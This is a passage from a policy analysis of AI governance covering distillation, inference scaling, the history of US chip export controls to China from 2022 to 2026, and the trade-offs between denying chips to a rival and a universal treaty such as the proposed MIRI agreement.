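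Reports from China suggest that defences against distillation have had some effect. One person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that they had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay, and another source said they had slowed Moonshot. But Moonshot reportedly responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A developer that can't copy the best model can copy the next best, so overall protection depends on the least careful leading company.

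Unlike limits on chips, limits on access don't weaken as training gets cheaper. But they work only while the owner keeps the model on its own servers, and a company that sells the model's answers to millions of customers can't keep them secret.

### More computation for each answer

A developer can also make up for less training by letting a model compute for longer on each question. The model might reason at greater length, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

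1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. Somebody still has to recognise the successful attempt. This is often easy with a software attack, because running it shows whether it works. It is much harder with a pathogen, because checking each design takes laboratory work.

Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when answering. Ansari points out that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one imposed any requirements on inference, and suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might require only 10^24 if the model computed for longer when answering. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that longer inference can replace this much training for dangerous abilities.

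If attackers could make up for less training by running a model many times, the trade would suit them well. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so with 100 billion parameters in use, 500 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 10^18 FLOP. That is about one H100-hour at the speed assumed earlier for training. The developer would have saved almost 10^26 FLOP in training, enough to solve 100 million problems this way. Someone who wants to break into one bank would not pay for the larger training run, though a company with millions of customers might prefer to.

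Some dangerous tasks may take far more inference than this. Barnett suggests that they might be possible only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring under a treaty. A task that took 10^24 FLOP, for example, would occupy 16 H100s for more than six years at the same speed. But separate attempts don't need to exchange data, so an attacker could spread them over a hundred small clusters with ordinary internet connections. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also expects that a shift towards inference will reduce the need for power-hungry data centres. To monitor effectively, governments would then need to know where most chips were, not only those at the largest sites.

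Extra inference can also produce a better model. A developer can have a model think at length, train it to give the resulting answers immediately, and then repeat the process with the improved version. Ord thinks this could lead to a form of recursive self-improvement. If a treaty let companies run existing models freely, they could generate the training data for this process, and only the treaty's limits on further training would stand in the way of training the model on it.

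### Why a leaked model still needs chips

Ord also gives the main reason to keep controlling chips after a leak. If a model is most capable when it uses a lot of computation for each answer, its weights are less useful to someone who has few chips. In the first version of the paper, Ord wrote that this would make open weights, and the protection of closed ones, less important. A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says it would "somewhat lower" their importance. The more cautious wording seems right, because inference keeps getting cheaper and some attackers need very few answers.

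The number of copies also matters. If each copy takes 16 H100s, 1,000 copies take 16,000, which draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. A thief with 16 chips can run only one copy. That copy can handle many requests at once, so the thief could use it for several tasks, but a company with 16,000 chips could still do about 1,000 times as much.

How much protection a limit on chips gives depends on the threat. A terrorist who wants instructions for making a pathogen may need only one copy of the model for a few days, so the limit would hardly matter. A government that wanted to automate its AI research, run thousands of hacking operations at once or replace a large part of its workforce would need many copies. Automated research would also need chips for experiments. Chip controls could therefore limit what a rival state did with a stolen AGI, even though they had failed to keep the state from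 getting one.

Defenders with many chips could also still run more copies than an attacker. But keeping the number of copies small would do little for a treaty meant to prevent any use of a dangerous AI, because one copy out of human control might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

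## How US chip controls have held up since 2022

Chip controls last only as long as the government behind them wants to keep them. Keeping them is difficult because chip makers lose sales, allied countries lose business, and the excluded country can retaliate. In the 1990s, the US government repeatedly loosened its limits on supercomputer exports under pressure from industry. It has faced these pressures over AI chips since October 2022, when President Biden's administration restricted their sale to China. President Trump's administration has both loosened and tightened the rules.

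### The first two rules and the chips designed around them

Under the October 2022 rule, BIS would normally refuse a licence to send a chip to China if the chip exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. To measure processing speed, BIS multiplies the operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles, and now calls the result total processing performance (TPP). The TPP limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the usual AI chip at the time, scored 4,992, and the H100 scores about 15,800. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second.

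The 2022 controls restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Slower links make large training runs less efficient, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to compensate. But for a year the rule barely limited how much computing power a Chinese company could buy.

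The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. It replaced the link-speed test with one for computing power per unit of chip area, so that nobody could sell the same power split across smaller chips. It also required a licence for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Officials knew that chip makers would adapt, and *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* relayed press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year.

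Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's raw arithmetic performance, with a TPP of about 2,400. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than inference, just before developers began to rely on models that reason at length.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. This may have been its most effective step, since memory is now the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips.

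### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In its last week, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies could buy nearly as many as they liked. Most other countries would have had national quotas equal to about 50,000 H100s each over three years, with exceptions for approved data centre companies. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out.

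The rule also controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It came closer to a nonproliferation regime than any other US rule has, because it covered models as well as chips and would have slowed their spread even to friendly countries.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took 18 months. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

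### The reversals of 2025

In April 2025, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the government reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from such sales. Critics pointed out that federal law forbids charging a fee for an export licence. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales.

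Nvidia then sold few H20 chips in China because Beijing discouraged companies there from buying them. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking.

On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. Without this "affiliates rule", a blacklisted company could keep buying through a subsidiary. Ten days later, China announced broad new controls on rare earths. At the end of October, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the US rule after six weeks in force, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

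### Selling the H200

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, in return for 25% of the revenue. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

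The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and may ship to China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

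The new policy applied only to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS would still presume denial of licences to ship chips to a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia, so on paper the company had a better chance of getting H200s in China than abroad.

By then, exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence to supply such a data centre. The 2023 rule had required one, but the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a new section of the regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older requirement still applied. It also let legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

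### Renting chips and the rule of November 2026

The chip controls had a large gap from the start, because Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could usually still rent one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

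The rule that narrows the remote-access loophole (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to the chips and does not classify renting out computing power as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this also covers later changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale.

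"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, in a single data centre or several that operate as one. At 30% of their top speed, those chips would take 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only about seven weeks for 10^24. The threshold stops Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place to train a leading model, but not from training smaller ones. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, then after three years, seven weeks on the same chips will be enough to train a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. A company might also stay under the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators.

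Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one face "future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more American chips. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

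The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass them on. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The remote-access rule exempts the computing systems behind recommendations on shopping and social media sites. The rule lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions.

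The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The United States now restricts rented chips more tightly, but no longer has a specific export control on the weights of models trained with them.

| Measure | Start | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed denial of leading AI chips to China | October 2022 | Ended for H200-class chips after 39 months; still applies to faster ones |
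| Licences for Chinese companies' operations abroad | November 2023 | In force, though exporters were unsure of it until BIS's guidance of May 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Government agreed to approve sales after three months |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended for a year after six weeks |
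| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | November 2026 | In force; existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 |

### Trade bargaining and chip makers' revenue

China has leverage in trade talks because it makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. When it began to require export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, some car factories soon had to stop work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later linked the reversal on the H20 to an agreement on magnets. The United States gave up the affiliates rule in a similar exchange. In both cases, it traded a technology control for something unrelated to AI.

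China's commerce ministry also objected to the November 2026 rule, saying the restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatening countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule nevertheless took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. This is some evidence that the administration will accept friction with China for the sake of chip controls, though AsiaOne notes that Trump has often threatened or imposed technology restrictions shortly before such meetings.

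Nvidia has the most money at stake. It earned about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China, including Hong Kong, in its financial year to January 2025. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Senator Jim Banks said in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. Rehman suspects that industry pressure is also why the deadlines in the Chip Security Act have grown longer since May 2025.

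Nvidia now earns much less in China. Faisal reports that it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. With less income to protect, it may have less reason to fight new controls. At December's Senate hearing, Banks questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the lobbying and remarked that Huang now supported the legislation.

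### Allies and enforcement

American controls on chipmaking equipment depend on the Netherlands and Japan, which adopted their own restrictions in 2023 under American pressure. Their companies still have a lot to lose, and ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Countries that host data centres also have conflicting interests. Malaysia wants the investment but says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, and both Malaysia and Singapore are investigating possible diversion, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

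BIS has few people to check on chips abroad. In 2024, one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. But the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, suggests staffing wasn't the only problem. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and visited the company's sites in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce, which was in charge, had not. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

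The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS therefore has to enforce a rule that it did not write and may not have wanted. That bodes poorly for enforcement, which depends on investigating data centres in dozens of countries.

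### Alarm in Congress

Congress has generally wanted stricter controls than the president. The House passed a bill to extend controls to remote access well before BIS acted, and Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls when he met Xi in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Megaspeed affair added to the pressure. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but was chief executive again when he testified in December. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

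Lawmakers have been trying since July to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills into the annual defence bill, and have nearly succeeded. China's embassy warned in July of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Faisal describes the other two bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers remote access.
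- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have already softened it, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

The three bills would make the controls more durable, because a president can reverse a BIS rule in a few weeks, as Trump has shown, but needs Congress to repeal a law. But if the president signs the package in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell sales will be guaranteed only until June 2028.

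### The case for selling

People who favour sales to China think the controls help Chinese chip makers most. Huang has argued that China has about half the world's AI researchers and that the United States is better off if they build on American technology. Nvidia's chips come with software that developers have used for years. If Chinese companies can't buy the chips, they will write software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei will get the revenue and experience it needs to compete in other countries. Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them addicted to American technology, while keeping the best chips at home.

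On this view, the United States loses little by selling a somewhat older chip, because its own companies already have better ones. BIS gave a similar reason for the January 2026 rule, saying it was needed to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

Opponents reply that Chinese developers' biggest shortage is computing power. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP, and once a chip is in China, no later rule can bring it back. They also doubt that American sales displace Chinese chips, because as long as China needs more chips than Huawei can supply, an imported H200 adds to China's total.

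Opponents of selling chips to China have the better argument for the next few years. The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period, because a protected home market gives Huawei a reason to invest. But it holds only if Beijing would let Chinese companies become dependent on Nvidia. Beijing discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, which suggests it would not. If China intends to replace American chips anyway, selling them gives it more computing power in the meantime.

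### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less general knowledge than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. Companies might exaggerate such difficulties to excuse a weaker product, but Chinese buyers have also paid smugglers for chips and rented others in Southeast Asia, which would make little sense if they could easily get enough at home.

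It is harder to show that scarce chips made Chinese models worse. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, a shortage of compute alone would put Chinese developers six months behind when American developers had 1.7 times as much. If it falls tenfold a year, the same lag would require a ratio of 3.2. The actual difference in spending is larger than either ratio, so Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage in other ways, such as distillation.

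DeepSeek found clever ways to work with the H800's slow links, and some people conclude that the controls failed, or even that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. But American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods too, so those methods needn't have reduced the American lead.

The lag is also a poor test of strict controls, because China has never faced them. Its companies could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and could rent better chips abroad until last month. They can still use the chips they bought in those years. If the November rule holds and the defences against distillation improve, the lag should grow over the next year or two. Reports that Chinese models may fall nine months behind suggest this could already be starting, though a single forecast is weak evidence.

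The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years, and had a larger effect on how many customers they can serve and how many experiments they can run. Nobody has measured that second effect well, and it may matter more as AI takes over research.

### What the reversals show about staying power

The measures that collapsed within months either imposed new burdens on allies or gave China a reason to retaliate immediately. The ban on the best chips has survived two administrations and four years of lobbying. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts."

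The chips that the US treats as too advanced for China have changed since 2022. That year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sought to keep out chips with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 if their interconnects were fast enough. By January 2026, it was willing to consider exports of chips with more than four times that score. Raising the threshold suits a policy of staying a generation ahead, but it doesn't keep a fixed capability from spreading, because older chips also become more useful. If the compute needed to train a model to a given capability fell threefold a year, one H100 in January 2026 could do training work that would have taken about 35 of them in October 2022.

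The United States has also maintained its controls under unusually easy conditions. Companies elsewhere have wanted all the AI chips Nvidia could supply, so refusing Chinese orders has cost the company less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. If demand fell and Nvidia had many unsold chips, the pressure to sell to China would be much greater.

The tightening of 2026 shows that a government can restore controls after loosening them, at least when lawmakers of both parties are alarmed. But it took a corporate scandal and a dispute between two departments, and 18 months passed between the end of the Diffusion Rule's enforcement and its replacement. If the training needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about 30-fold in 18 months. A control meant to keep rivals behind can survive such a gap, but one meant to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone might not,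 because the chips sold in the meantime would still be in use when the rules came back.

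## Denying chips to a rival or binding everyone

US chip controls are meant to keep China behind while American companies build the best AI they can. The MIRI agreement would stop companies in both countries from doing that. Belfield sees the chip controls as an early form of a non-proliferation regime, but the controls and an agreement that binds both countries may interfere with each other.

Under denial, a state or alliance keeps building AI while withholding chips from a rival. Under a universal regime, every member limits its own AI and helps impose the same limits on outsiders. Both designs depend on the same few chip factories and require governments to know where the chips are. They differ mainly in who has a reason to cooperate.

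### What CoCom and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

The closest precedent for denial is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep weapons and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc, and soon applied it to China too. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, which each enforced under its own laws. CoCom didn't need the consent of the countries it targeted, so it offered them nothing in return.

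CoCom did need the consent of its members' companies, which lost sales. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The two firms profited from sales that put the whole alliance at risk. The Soviet Union also copied what it couldn't buy, and from the early 1970s it built computers modelled on IBM's System/360. Soviet computing still stayed years behind, though central planning was probably as much to blame as CoCom. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Russia helped found its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but only after the Cold War had ended.

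The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, needed the consent of the countries it restrained, so it had to offer them something. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. They could also be more confident that their neighbours weren't building a bomb, which probably mattered more to many of them than the technology.

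Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) deserves some of the credit, as do American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons. But the NPT is an imperfect model for a universal AI regime because it let its five strongest members keep their weapons, while the MIRI agreement would require even the two leading AI powers to stop developing advanced AI.

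| Regime | Whom it restrains | What it offers them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | The Soviet bloc and China | Nothing | Each member's own officials |
| US chip controls | Mainly China | Some older chips, under licence | US officials |
| NPT | All members except five | Civilian technology, inspected neighbours and a promise of disarmament | An international agency |
| MIRI agreement | All members, including the US and China | Supervised use of chips and assurance that rivals have stopped | An international body, plus American and Chinese inspectors and spies |

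### What a government gains by cheating

China has no reason to comply with controls designed to hold it back, so enforcement depends on chip makers, dealers and the countries that chips pass through. But each smuggled shipment adds little to China's total. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so another 1,000 would add less than 0.04%. Smuggling changes the balance much only on the scale that Epoch AI estimates, which is hundreds of thousands of chips.

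The same 1,000 chips would help a state far more if it were cheating on a universal limit. Under the assumptions behind the MIRI thresholds, they could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, 30 times the agreement's legal maximum. If training needs fall threefold a year, a 30-fold lead equals about three years of progress, and the other members would not be advancing in the meantime.

Whether a government wants that lead depends on what it thinks the resulting AI would do. Let B be the benefit of a successful secret project, q the chance that the AI escapes control, and D the damage if it does. Let p be the chance that other members catch the project in time, and L the cost of their punishment. Cheating pays on average if

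(1 − p)[(1 − q)B − qD] > pL.

Suppose the damage would be ten times as large as the benefit. A government that puts q at 10% expects to lose even if nobody catches it, because 0.9B − 1B is negative. A government that puts q at 5% expects to gain 0.45B from an undetected project. If the punishment were a loss equal to half of B, inspectors would need a 47% chance of catching that government to remove the expected gain from cheating. If the government put q at 1%, they would need a 64% chance.

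These values are invented, and no cabinet decides this way, but they show why a universal regime depends so heavily on shared beliefs about the danger. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If both governments believed that and cared about it as much as the example assumes, neither would want to cheat. A government that thought the chance was 1% might be tempted to cheat, and its rival wouldn't know which figure it believed.

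Suspicion makes cheating more attractive. A government that expects its rival to build a dangerous AI anyway cannot avoid the danger by holding back, and may prefer to build it first. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons for every member but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its weapons programme, and some of the people running it reportedly assumed that the Americans were doing the same.

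This is why verification takes up so much of the MIRI draft, which also lets the United States and China gather their own evidence. However, inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks. Denying chips to a rival requires much less verification. The US government may want to know how many chips China has, but it doesn't have to show anyone what American companies are doing with theirs.

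### How falling costs affect the two designs

Denying chips to China is meant to preserve the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, and cheaper training doesn't change that ratio because it helps both sides. China would trail by fewer years if the compute needed for training fell faster, but the United States could still consider the policy a success when China reached an ability that American companies had already surpassed.

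A universal limit meant to keep AI below a fixed level of capability has to become stricter each year as training becomes more efficient, and errors in the chip records become more serious. Suppose a member undercounts its chips by 500 and training efficiency triples each year. After two years, those 500 chips could do training that would originally have taken 4,500. Even if the member made an honest mistake, its rivals have much more reason to worry. Countries outside the regime also become a greater concern, since one that was too poor to build a dangerous AI when the regime began may be able to afford it later.

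The two designs therefore call for opposite policies on research. A state practising denial wants its own researchers to find better methods as fast as possible, ideally without publishing them, while a universal regime depends on everyone finding them slowly. If the United States spent five years on denial before seeking an agreement, the methods American companies found in that time would make the agreement harder to enforce.

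### The argument that denial makes an agreement harder

Denying a country a technology gives it a reason to build its own. In June 1959 the Soviet Union, then China's ally, refused to hand over a promised prototype of an atomic bomb. Chinese scientists built their own bomb, codenamed 596 after the year and month of the refusal, and tested it in 1964.

Chips seem to be going the same way, though slowly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because China was trying to "build out their own chip stack". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying China is "probably many years behind". The conditions attached to H200 sales may have put some buyers off. But China has lost access to Nvidia chips several times in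 four years, so it has good reason not to depend on them, even when they are on sale again.

A second chip supply chain would weaken a universal regime more than it weakens denial. It would only have to be fairly large to stop inspectors from counting the world's chips at a few foreign factories. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed, and the US controls give China a reason to loosen them sooner.

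Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. An agreement would require China to register those chips. Their owners would have to admit how they got them, so they would first want an amnesty. Without one, denying chips to China gives its companies a reason to hide the records that a treaty would need.

The controls also make it harder for China to believe that American talk of safety is sincere. President Xi Jinping opposed protectionism in a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, two days after Washington announced its restrictions on rented chips (AsiaOne, *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit*, 2026). In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had called for a "fair and equitable global AI governance system" with the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua, *China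 is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing probably would not consider a system fair if it preserved an American lead that chip controls had helped create.

The better denial works, the larger the US lead in AI, and the more the American government would give up by joining an agreement that binds everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would cede that lead. A president who has fought politically to build it will find it hard to tell voters and Nvidia that it no longer matters.

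### The argument that denial creates leverage

Supporters of controls can reply that the United States needs something to trade. The NPT attracted members partly with civilian nuclear technology, and a similar offer of chips in return for inspections would mean little to a country that could buy as many as it liked. Denying China chips also leaves it worse off without an agreement, which should make an agreement more attractive.

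The United States has already used its export controls in bargaining. While negotiating with China over rare earths and magnets, it allowed sales of the H20 chip and suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So China valued relief from controls, at least in 2025. But the United States used that leverage to get supplies for its factories and obtained no limits on AI.

Denying chips to China may also produce verification methods and experience that an agreement binding everyone could use. The United States has begun to track exported chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. If the Chip Security Act passes, officials and companies will gain several years' experience verifying where chips are, and engineers will learn which location checks work. But an agreement would have to cover American data centres too, and no Chinese government would trust records that only Americans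 could check. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips.

A lead can also make restraint less risky. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If chip controls lengthen the American lead by a few months, American companies can slow down for about that long without falling behind. This would give safety researchers more time, but the pause would be much shorter than the decades-long one MIRI has in mind.

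The leverage argument will weaken once China's memory shortage eases, which Epoch AI expects by 2030, because an offer of American chips will then probably be worth less. Someone who defends denial as preparation for an agreement should therefore want to start negotiating within a few years, with chip controls open to negotiation. The Trump administration hasn't proposed such talks. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for keeping that lead.

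Diplomacy in 2026 gives each side of this dispute some support. The new restrictions on rented chips didn't stop Xi from meeting President Trump three days later and calling for cooperation on AI safety, so denying chips hasn't made talks impossible. But the talks have required very little of either government. A better test would be whether China would admit chip inspectors while the controls were in force, or in exchange for lifting some of them.

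### What the United States and China have agreed

By 5 December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to limit training or chips.

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson described it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This arrangement gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but negotiators may be tempted to trade concessions on AI safety against concessions on tariffs or soybeans.

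Trump played down expectations during Xi's state visit later that month, shortly before their summit talks. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). The two leaders then agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another round in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

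According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear in September which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaty to limit the two sides' nuclear missiles. If training needs fall threefold a year, they fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years, so a similar wait would be much more harmful for AI.

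Bessent set out somewhat more ambitious plans on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests would help a universal regime, whose members would need to agree on which models were dangerous, but they would also help two countries that intended to keep developing advanced models.

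Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should be left to AI alone. Xinhua's account doesn't include this agreement, and neither government has explained how the other could verify it.

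Trump's own position is unclear. On the day of the meeting, he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). He also told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Both statements are far from the inspectors, registers and air strikes in the MIRI agreement.

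The leaders left their dispute over chip controls unresolved. They expect to meet once more in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, thinks both sides may start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. That may be sensible diplomacy, but in MIRI's gradual route to a treaty, the two countries notify each other of major training runs before they negotiate limits, whereas the incident channel would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong.

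### The United Nations and the Paris Call

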